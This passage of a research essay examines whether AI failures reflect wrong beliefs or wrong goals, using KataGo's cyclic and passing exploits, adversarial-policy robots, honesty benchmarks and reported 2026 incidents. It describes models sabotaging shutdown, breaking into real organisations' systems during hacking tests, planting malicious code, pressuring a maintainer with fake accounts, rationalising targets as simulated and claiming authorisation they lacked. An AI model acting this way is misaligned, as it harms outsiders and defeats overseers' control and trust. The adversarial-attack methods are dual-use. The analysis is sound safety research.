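Wu has suggested that the network counts the same information more than once when a group forms a ring. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all the group's stones, passing it from each stone to the next. In a ring, that information can return to where it started, and the network may have no way to avoid counting it again. It might then treat a ring with three liberties as if it had six or nine, and so rate it as very safe. This would explain why completing a ring changes the evaluation so much when it makes almost no difference to the game. The network receives some information about liberties as an input, so the mistake would have to come from how it uses that information.

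The transformer's defeat shows that the weakness does not require convolution, which had been a plausible cause because it passes information between neighbouring points. The choice of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that alternated between convolutional and transformer blocks. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions in which the ring had already formed. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against the original adversary before losing to its successors.

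Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. Rings are rare in normal games, and an opponent with the same blind spot will seldom exploit one when it appears, so the network gets little training on how dangerous they are. Ju and colleagues' experiment complicates this explanation because both of their networks learned by imitating a million games between strong human players. A convolutional network can evidently have the weakness without any self-play, although the one they tested was small and may have lost some games through ordinary lack of skill. Human games, like self-play games, contain few rings.

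Besides rarely encountering rings, the network seems to generalize poorly from the rings it has seen to other kinds, which would help explain why adding rings to the training games failed to solve the problem. Fights between large groups vary enormously in their shapes and numbers of liberties, and a ring can appear in any of them. Training on more kinds of attack might eventually cover enough of these cases, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

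All these attacks were on networks from 2024 or earlier. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a summer 2026 notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says that KataGo's developers have since released a major new network design based on transformers. The notice reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. The transformer built by Tseng and colleagues lost to a newly trained adversary, so the new design would have to be tested against one too before anyone could conclude that the weakness has gone.

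## Whether KataGo's goal is intact when it is exploited

Part of KataGo's goal is written in code, whereas an observer has to infer the delivery robot's goal from its trips. Wang and colleagues explain that when KataGo's search reaches a position where the game is over, the result comes from the game simulator, a fixed program that counts the board, rather than from the neural network. An opponent can't change that program by placing stones, so if this code were KataGo's whole goal, every attack would leave the goal intact. But for most of a game, the search stops long before the final position, and KataGo then depends on its learned value estimate.

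The search also aims for slightly more than a win. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the utility of finishing a game x points ahead:

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is a smaller bonus for points, where x₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the board's width, and c was 0.4 for most of the training run Wu describes. Wu added the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap.

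### The case for a lost skill

We can infer a belief from KataGo's move only because we also know its utility function. Suppose KataGo expects to win by 40 points and can either save its ring or play elsewhere. Saving the ring keeps the 40-point lead, for a utility of 1. Playing elsewhere gains another 10 points if the ring survives, for a utility of about 1.12, but leads to a 60-point loss if White captures the ring, for a utility of about −1.35. If the search compares the two moves correctly, KataGo will play elsewhere only when it puts the chance of capture below about 5%. Without the bonus for points, any chance of capture would be reason enough to save the ring. The bonus can therefore explain the cyclic losses only if KataGo also badly underestimates the chance of capture.

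KataGo's value estimate is more direct evidence of that error, since it usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. If KataGo evaluated the position correctly but pursued a goal other than winning, its estimate would fall as the ring ran out of liberties, and it would play elsewhere anyway.

More search also reduces the losses. Extra visits let KataGo examine more consequences of its moves but do not change u(x). If KataGo's goal were wrong, more search should make KataGo better at pursuing it, and there would be no reason to expect more wins.

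It is also hard to find another goal that fits KataGo's moves. A program with the goal of building rings would defend them, and one with the goal of capturing stones would take the group inside the ring. The goal of winning, combined with a false judgement that the ring is safe, explains both KataGo's strong play against other opponents and its neglect of the ring. Wu also describes strong Go programs in terms of skill, and Scientific American quotes him calling them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

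### The case for a learned proxy

Unlike PlaNet, KataGo does not need to learn a transition model or a reward model, because its code contains the exact rules for placing stones and scoring a finished board. It instead learns to estimate the final result from an unfinished position. This estimate combines facts about the game with a standard of success, and the search uses it to choose moves. An error in the estimate could therefore count as an error in the goal.

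The search averages the network's estimates with correct results from the game simulator, so those results do not immediately override a wrong estimate. Suppose the search has examined 1,000 positions after a certain move, and the network has wrongly given KataGo a 0.99 chance of winning in each. The search then begins to reach finished games that KataGo has lost, each of which counts as 0. The average falls to 0.9 only after 100 of these losses. Until enough losses accumulate, the learned estimates outweigh the coded goal.

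On this view, KataGo competently seeks positions that its network rates highly. Those positions usually led to wins in self-play, but they often lead to losses when the board contains a ring of stones. "Reach highly rated positions" therefore looks like a proxy that matched the intended goal only in training. Langosco and colleagues similarly interpreted the CoinRun critic's preference for the end of the level as misgeneralization.

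The problem with this argument is that it applies to every mistake. Any program with a learned evaluation chooses moves that the evaluation favours, so even a beginner-level program's ordinary blunder would count as pursuing a wrong goal. The CoinRun critic's error could also be a wrong prediction of where reward would come from. The actor's behaviour was better evidence of a wrong goal in that experiment, because the actor ran past coins in plain view. KataGo, by contrast, often changes its move once its search has examined enough of the positions in which it loses the ring.

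### The definitions applied to the ring

In a two-player game, a purposeful player with the right goal can earn low reward because the opponent wins. KataGo's cyclic loss seems to meet the agents-and-devices definition of goal misgeneralization, since KataGo loses the game and most of its moves are clearly purposeful, but a human professional's loss to KataGo would meet it for the same reason. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems with several agents do not fit their framework naturally.

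Their informal description is more useful because it also requires the agent to appear to pursue a different reward from the intended one. The only alternative goal that predicts KataGo's moves better than "win" is "reach positions that this network rates highly". But stating that goal in full would require including a copy of the network. This is much like the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed, in which the reward function rewards whatever the policy does.

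Shah and colleagues require that a system be able to quickly learn to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. Whether KataGo meets this requirement depends on how broadly we define the setting. In the nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits, so it is capable of winning if the setting is a single adversary. But months of training on cyclic positions did not protect KataGo from new variations, which suggests that it cannot quickly learn to defend against cyclic attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily.

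Neither the broad nor the narrow setting makes KataGo's loss a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Under the broad setting, KataGo lacks the capability, so the loss is a capability failure. Under the narrow one, it has the capability, but the definition also requires its behaviour to fit some other goal, and the only candidate is a goal that copies whatever the network does.

The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cannot be used to classify KataGo's defeat, because it covers only agents whose policies are optimal in training. Wang and colleagues point out that optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go.

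### The passing attack

Before finding the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. When two people finish a game of Go, they both pass, agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The researchers instead used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board without this agreement. After two consecutive passes, every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

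Suppose the adversary plays Black, KataGo plays White, and each has 35 stones on the board. Black has used 25 stones to wall off a corner containing 92 empty points. White has fenced off the rest of the board, where Black's other 10 stones are scattered among 199 connected empty points. Any experienced player would consider those 10 stones dead.

| Scoring | Black | White, including 6.5 for moving second | Result |
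|---|---|---|---|
| Human players remove the dead stones | 25 + 92 = 117 | 35 + 10 + 199 + 6.5 = 250.5 | White wins by 133.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 25 + 10 + 92 = 127 | 35 + 6.5 = 41.5 | Black wins by 85.5 |

White could win under either method by playing on and capturing the scattered stones. But if White passes, Black also passes, and the game ends with Black ahead.

The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move, KataGo's network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points.

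Neural networks can learn to judge these positions correctly. Near the end of these games, the adversary's network had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. These correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points.

The version of Tromp-Taylor used in these games, and also in KataGo's training, makes one exception for dead stones. Under KataGo's official rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. Before scoring, the simulator removes opposing stones from territory that pass-alive groups surround. In the lost games, the groups surrounding KataGo's territory were not pass-alive, so the scattered stones stayed on the board.

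In the researchers' tests, the adversary could not exploit KataGo once KataGo used at least 32 visits per move, which is a small amount of search. The loss is only two passes away, so even a shallow search can reach the end of the game and get the correct result from the simulator.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. With this rule, KataGo playing without search won all 1,000 games against the adversary. But the rule also makes KataGo play on in games that are already decided, which frustrates human opponents, and it causes blunders in a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one seki, the ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the modified KataGo has to play into the standoff and can lose by 25.5.

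### A rival goal that fits

The passing attack is a better candidate for a goal failure than the cyclic attack. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to its understanding of the reward. When KataGo's network passes, it is wrong about the reward, because it misjudges whether the finished board counts as a win. In the cyclic attack it misjudges whether White can capture a ring, which is a question about how the game works.

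In the passing attack, KataGo also achieves a simple rival goal, winning by a huge margin as human players would count the board. If allowing 32 visits counts as a quick adjustment, KataGo is capable of achieving the intended goal too. The passing attack then fits Shah and colleagues' definition much better than the cyclic attack does.

The network's prediction is evidence against this interpretation. The network receives the scoring rules as an input, and training adjusted its value estimate to predict who wins under them. If it judged the position correctly but favoured human scoring, it should predict a loss and pass anyway, but it predicts an easy win.

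However, KataGo without search chooses its moves from the policy output alone. That output could disagree with the value estimate, as the CoinRun actor and critic did, so the forecast is limited evidence about why KataGo passes. Researchers could test the policy output by changing only the rules input. Under KataGo's version of Japanese-style scoring, passing is safe because two passes lead to a cleanup phase in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. If the network were much more likely to pass under those rules, it would evidently be taking the scoring into account but misjudging the board. If it were equally likely to pass under either set of rules, it would seem to have learned a habit that ignores the scoring.

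### A bug or a feature

Soon after the researchers announced the passing attack, people argued on an online forum about whether it was a real failure. One commenter said that KataGo exists to serve human players and would have won these games under the rules humans use. In the commenter's view, KataGo had pursued what people care about instead of optimizing for a technicality of computer scoring.

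One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several rule sets, including the one used in the match. The attack was therefore a real exploit, which triggered a failure the network had been trained to avoid. The researcher added that KataGo detects the danger when it searches more, which would be strange if it were simply playing by human rules.

Another commenter doubted that training had taught the network much about this danger. The simulator always applied the rule, but positions where it mattered may have been too rare in self-play for the network to learn much from them. The commenter accepted that the network misjudges these positions and that search corrects the mistake, but thought that whether this is a bug or a feature depends on what KataGo is trying to do.

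The table shows how the verdict changes with the intended goal.

| Intended goal | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Win under the rules set for the match | KataGo fails | KataGo fails |
| Win as human players would count the board | KataGo succeeds | KataGo fails |
| Judge positions reliably for human players | The forecast of a win is right by their counting | The forecast of a win is wrong |

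The cyclic attack is a failure whichever goal we choose, because White actually captures the ring. Whether the passing attack is also a failure depends on whose intention counts. KataGo's design offers some guidance. It includes optional settings for more human-like play, one of which encourages KataGo to pass when the game seems to be nearly over. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo with these settings off. Since KataGo has a separate setting for human-friendly passing, it is presumably meant to follow the stated rules when that setting is off. By that standard, the early pass is a mistake, even though it suits human players.

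### Robots that do better without seeing their opponent

If misleading positions cause the losses and KataGo's goal is intact, removing whatever misleads it should restore good play. Hiding the opponent's stones from a Go program would make the game unplayable, but an earlier experiment did something similar with simulated robots. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied humanoid robots that had learned several games through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner observes its own body and the positions of the blocker's joints.

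The researchers trained an adversarial blocker against a fixed copy of the runner, using less than 3% as many steps as the runner's training. This blocker lies on the ground in contorted positions and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. They then masked the runner's view by replacing the blocker's actual position with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the masked runner |
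|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, but the adversary could hardly ever beat it. Masking changed only the runner's input, so it cannot have repaired a faulty goal. Whatever made the runner head for the finish line must already have been present in the games it lost to the adversary without masking.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the normal runner, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to cause the failure. Gleave and colleagues also compared the activations inside the victims' networks with those produced by a normal opponent. The adversaries produced the most unusual activations, but those produced by random opponents were almost as unusual. The adversarial blocker wins because it learned in training the particular positions that disrupt this runner.

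The runner's observations were accurate when it lost, and the mask replaced the blocker's true position with a false one. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, which never does worse on average by having more information. Unlike the delivery robot, which needed its old map corrected, the runner already had accurate information but responded to it badly. KataGo is in a similar position, since its input shows every stone of the ring correctly.

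The experiment does not show what the runner's goal was, because the researchers did not move the finish line. A runner that had only learned to run forward could have produced the same results, and masking would then have restored its pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

The closest equivalent to masking in Go is the rule against early passing. It removes one option without changing KataGo's network, and KataGo goes from almost always losing to always winning. But this is weaker evidence about the goal than masking, because a program that has to keep playing will tend to capture the scattered stones eventually, whatever its goal is.

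### When "intact" has a clear meaning

We can call the goal of KataGo with search intact if it would play to win given accurate value estimates, with its utility and search unchanged. In the cyclic attack, KataGo would then save the ring, because its search would rate playing elsewhere as losing. In this sense its goal is intact during the attack, and the loss is a capability failure.

But this claim is modest, because the same would be true of almost any blunder by a program with the right objective in its code. We can learn little from it about systems such as PlaNet, whose learned reward model may be wrong.

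Without search, KataGo's network chooses moves directly and doesn't use the coded utility. Researchers can still ask how its moves would change under different scoring rules or after more training, but the program then has no separate goal that they could hold fixed while correcting everything else. Unlike the cyclic attack, the passing attack works only when KataGo searches very little or not at all, which is when the coded goal has little or no influence on its moves.

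## Telling a deceived system from one with bad values

KataGo loses its ring of stones because it wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and more search often corrects the mistake. A false belief is harder to classify when the system had good evidence against it, or when the belief happens to permit what the system was already doing.

Suppose the delivery firm holds practice runs in a plywood copy of its building. The robot is allowed to break through locked doors in the copy but not in the real building. If it one day breaks through a real door, there are at least four possible explanations.

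| Robot | What it believed | What it does if someone tells it the building is real |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived | It was in the copy, because the firm had said so and nothing suggested otherwise | Stops |
| Ruthless | It was in the real building | Carries on |
| Careless | It was probably in the copy, though it never looked out of the window to check | Stops, but may not check next time |
| Self-serving | It was in the copy, because it explained away the street outside and the staff at their desks | May explain away the message too |

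The deceived robot has a capability failure, the ruthless robot has a goal failure, and a careless robot could have either. Suppose finishing a delivery is worth 10, breaking a real door is worth −100, and the robot thinks there is a 0.95 chance that it is in the copy. Going straight ahead has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5. Looking out of the window first is worth −1, but it lets the robot go ahead only if it is in the copy. This has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5, so a robot with these values would look first.

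A robot that counts a broken door as a loss of only 20 does not look first, because going straight ahead is then worth 9. It would still stop if someone told it that the building was real, since 10 − 20 is negative, so it passes the correction test even though its values caused the accident. But an overconfident robot with the right values would also go ahead without looking. If it put the chance of being in the copy at 0.99, going ahead would be worth 9 and looking first 8.9. A robot that never considers looking has a planning fault instead.

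The self-serving robot is a problem for the theory, which treats beliefs and values as separate inputs to a decision. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 that it is in the copy, then notices three independent signs, each four times as likely in the real building. The odds should fall to 19 to 64, a probability of about 0.23. If the robot dismisses each sign because it wants to finish the delivery, its probability stays at 0.95 and it breaks the door. It then acts on a false belief that it holds partly because of its goal. Its mistakes should all favour the conclusion that lets it carry on, whereas a merely clumsy reasoner would make mistakes in both directions.

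### Truthful answers and honest answers

One way to find out what a system believes is to ask it, but the answer could be wrong because the system is mistaken or because it is lying. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the difference using the true model of the environment, M*, and the agent's own model, Mᴬ. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if y is the value the agent considers most probable, given what it observes:

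Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′, with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ

The paper's running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose the wind gauge jams and shows no wind during a storm. If the AI doesn't know about the fault, answering "calm" is honest but not truthful. If it believes the gauge but answers "stormy" to make the forecast more exciting, the answer is truthful but dishonest. The definitions assume that the AI correctly perceives the gauge's reading, and that Mᴬ contains the same variables as M*, so that a question means the same thing in both.

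The paper proves that, in suitable environments, an answer from a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is true. Rewarding true answers might therefore train honesty, but only if the people or programs judging the answers don't make mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn. If they do, every agent that earns the highest possible reward will reproduce those mistakes, even those it knows are wrong.

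Neither definition depends on how the agent came to have its model. When the self-serving robot reports that it is in the plywood copy, it is being honest, because by then it believes this. The ruthless robot could also be honest about which building it is in.

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, applies a similar distinction to language models. In each of its more than 1,000 examples, the researchers first ask a model about a fact in neutral ways to establish what it believes. They then give it a reason to say something else, such as by having it write on behalf of a company with something to hide. They measure honesty by comparing this second statement with the model's belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 30 models, the larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

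The method works only if the model holds the same belief when it answers the neutral question and the pressured one. If pressure changes what a model believes, as it does with the self-serving robot, the benchmark will count an honest report of the new belief as a lie.

### When clearer instructions are enough

Sometimes the false belief is about what the designers want. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

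Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same set-up in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it regarded finishing the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model stopped resisting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the same wording.

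A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist under the new wording as under the old. The result therefore favours the simpler explanation that the models had misjudged which instruction took priority. Their default behaviour is still a concern, because when they had to decide the priority themselves, they sometimes put the task ahead of human control.

### Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

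In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

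Anthropic revised this conclusion and disclosed a fourth incident that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The earlier conclusion had relied on what the models said they believed. To test those beliefs, the researchers returned to points in the original transcripts, edited what the model had just seen or been thinking, and let it continue many times.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company had arranged to take part. In unedited reruns, the model continued to engage with the company's system about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and that engagement was mostly limited to reading data. A note from the operator prohibiting access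 reduced the rate to zero.

A correction test on this model would have given the wrong answer if the researchers had corrected only the belief that the exercise was fictional, because the belief that mattered was about permission. The model was also careless about permission, since its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When asked, it said in 75% of cases that it was authorised, but when the researchers then asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it always admitted that it had no permission.

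An internal research model did check whether the internet it had reached was real. It used about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and decided that the internet was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when the researchers reran that moment, allowing up to ten further actions, the model backed down only 5.5% of the time. It always backed down if they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did if they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is how a deceived system should respond, but the model had reached its belief in a suspect way. During the investigation it read 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, read 66% of them that way.

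The gap was much larger for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the outputs it had received to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

Some of this gap is reasonable. The original model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and a sound reasoner would give that some weight. But suppose the instructions justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each suspicious output was four times as likely on the real internet. Five independent outputs would bring the odds to about even, and the model received hundreds. The outputs were not independent, because an elaborate enough replica would account for all of them at once. The model adopted roughly this theory but never tested it systematically.

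Anthropic also suggests a more innocent source for the theory. Many of its models' training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. That would be an ordinary factual mistake, but it cannot explain how Mythos 5 behaved when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real, just before the model committed to an attack. The share of reruns in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time.

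When the researchers added a blunter correction, a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued the attack by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it gave some weight to whether its targets were real, but hints were not enough to change what it did.

The timing of the reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when it had just read a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers suspect that a model's recent activity makes it inclined to continue, and that this inclination also affects how it interprets new evidence.

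The model's answers were unstable too. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Tools for reading its internal activity found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 points where it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. This might be evidence of concealed doubt, but the tools sometimes produce false readings, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak. The company found no sign that the model was deliberately misleading anyone or had any goal beyond the exercise.

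### Telling the model that its target is real

Mythos 5 was involved in another incident that July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Nobody was harmed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute still did not know when the model "understood it was taking real world action".

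Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran something close to a correction test. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

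After an average of about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The deceived robot would have stopped once it had the facts. Mythos 5 behaved more like the ruthless robot, but its response to the prohibition suggests a narrower fault than a wish to do harm. Its behavior fits a goal of completing the task by any means not expressly forbidden, giving little weight to the effects on outsiders. Its designers intended it to leave outsiders alone, so this is a goal failure.

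Carelessness explains part of it. The models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in their reasoning in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model. A model may be able to state a fact when asked and still not use it when acting. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

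The researchers also found signs of self-serving belief. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it isn't evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of reasoning skill is an unlikely cause.

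One plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 additions failed here. The incidents were different, but the position of the correction may also have mattered. Anthropic put its statement in the last output before the decision, whereas the additions were in a summary that the model read before continuing for many turns. The reminder about permitted systems quickly lost its effect, so a correction in a summary might too. Neither team tested this directly.

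Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the replay, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a wider difference between models in Anthropic's own replay of the incident, where Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point and three other models did so in 0–13%.

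To see whether the behaviour was common, Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. They recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main explanation stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
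| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would be too difficult. Like the robot whose faulty predictions kept it away from the loading bay, GPT-5.5 might behave worse if it became more skilled.

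### When the system doubts the correction

How convincing a correction has to be depends on what the system already believes and on the stakes. If it cannot check, the robot with the right values goes ahead whenever it thinks the chance of being in the plywood copy is above 0.9, because at 0.9 a 10% risk of losing 100 cancels the 10 it gains. If it starts at 0.95, its odds are 19 to 1, and they have to fall below 9 to 1 before it stops. The message "this is the real building" stops the robot only if it thinks such a message is at least 2.1 times as likely in the real building as in the copy. If the firm often pins up the same message during practice, the robot will ignore it even though its values are right.

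The replays had this difficulty because the correction in them, that the target was real, was false. The researchers could not let a model attack real people again, so a model that dismissed the correction would have been right. Anthropic had the same problem when it built a simulated version of the hacking exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but in every one of those runs it reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake.

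Disbelief probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior in the replay. Its answers changed as the additions accumulated, so it was taking the information into account at least when answering questions. In the 100 simulated exercises, it rarely stated that its tools were returning made-up results. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay because they could not tell how it would have behaved if it had believed the results were real.

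A model can also look better than it is because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of the exercises. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, mentioned this possibility much more often. Their improvement could come from better values or from recognising the test, and the experiments cannot separate the two.

Doubt about a correction does not excuse everything a system does next. At one point in Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and planned to go on. The robot in the plywood copy had the same 5% doubt, and with the right values it would have looked out of the window. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure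 even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

Researchers can also make the convenient belief less useful without changing the facts. Anthropic did this by telling its internal research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. When the model got this option as its original target went down, it always gave up within four turns. When it got the option only later, while already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The model had no new evidence in either case about which systems were real, so the pressure to finish must have been a large part of why it looked for other targets.

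## Whether fragile skills predict fragile values

KataGo played at a superhuman level for years before an opponent trained to beat it found the cyclic attack, and months of training on cyclic groups of stones did not remove the weakness. Some researchers take this as a warning about values. AI systems learn what to aim for by much the same methods as they learn to play Go. If a superhuman skill can have a flaw that ordinary use never reveals and further training does not fix, a system that behaves well in every test may have a similar flaw in its values.

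Inferring fragile values from fragile skills requires four premises. The first is that skills and values come from the same learning process, so a flaw in the process affects both. The second is that training covers some situations too rarely for the system to learn the right response, as self-play did with rings. The third is that training on known failures leaves related failures in place. The fourth is that something searches for the remaining gaps, because a gap does no harm if the situation that exposes it never arises.

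The premise that skills and values come from a shared process mostly holds for language models, since one network stores both a model's ability to do arithmetic and its tendency to be polite. But the same process can produce a robust skill and a fragile goal, as it did in CoinRun, where the obstacles varied between training levels but the coin's position stayed the same. How fragile each one is depends on what varied in training, which may have covered a system's skills much better or much worse than its values.

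### Size and defences in language models

A large language model might have fewer gaps than a Go program because it has learned from text on almost every subject. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text and adjusts them until the model changes its answer, although the correct answer stays the same. The researchers counted only cases that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so mistakes it already made did not affect the results.

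Larger models were sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. All the Pythia models classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so their normal performance gave little indication of how they would do under attack.

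Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks. Within five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. They tested how far this protection extended by moving the added tokens to other places in the text. The larger models kept most of their protection when the tokens came 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably protected when they came at the beginning. The defence worked better against close variations of the attack than distant ones. KataGo showed a similar pattern when it learned to beat familiar rings and then lost to new ones.

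For a model of any given size, attackers gained more from doubling their computing power than defenders did. The gap narrowed as models grew, so defenders may eventually have the advantage if the trend continues. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is an essay from FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the work on Go attacks. It gives subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It also points out that codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades before cryptographers developed ciphers that have so far resisted attack.

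One of Howe and colleagues' tasks comes closer to testing values. They measured how often Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests, with and without an attack. The larger models refused more often without the attack and also resisted it better. The researchers think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had safety training, and larger models learn from it more efficiently. Good behaviour and its robustness can therefore improve together when developers train for them, but the experiment gives no reason to expect larger size alone to improve either.

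### When the judge has the weak skill

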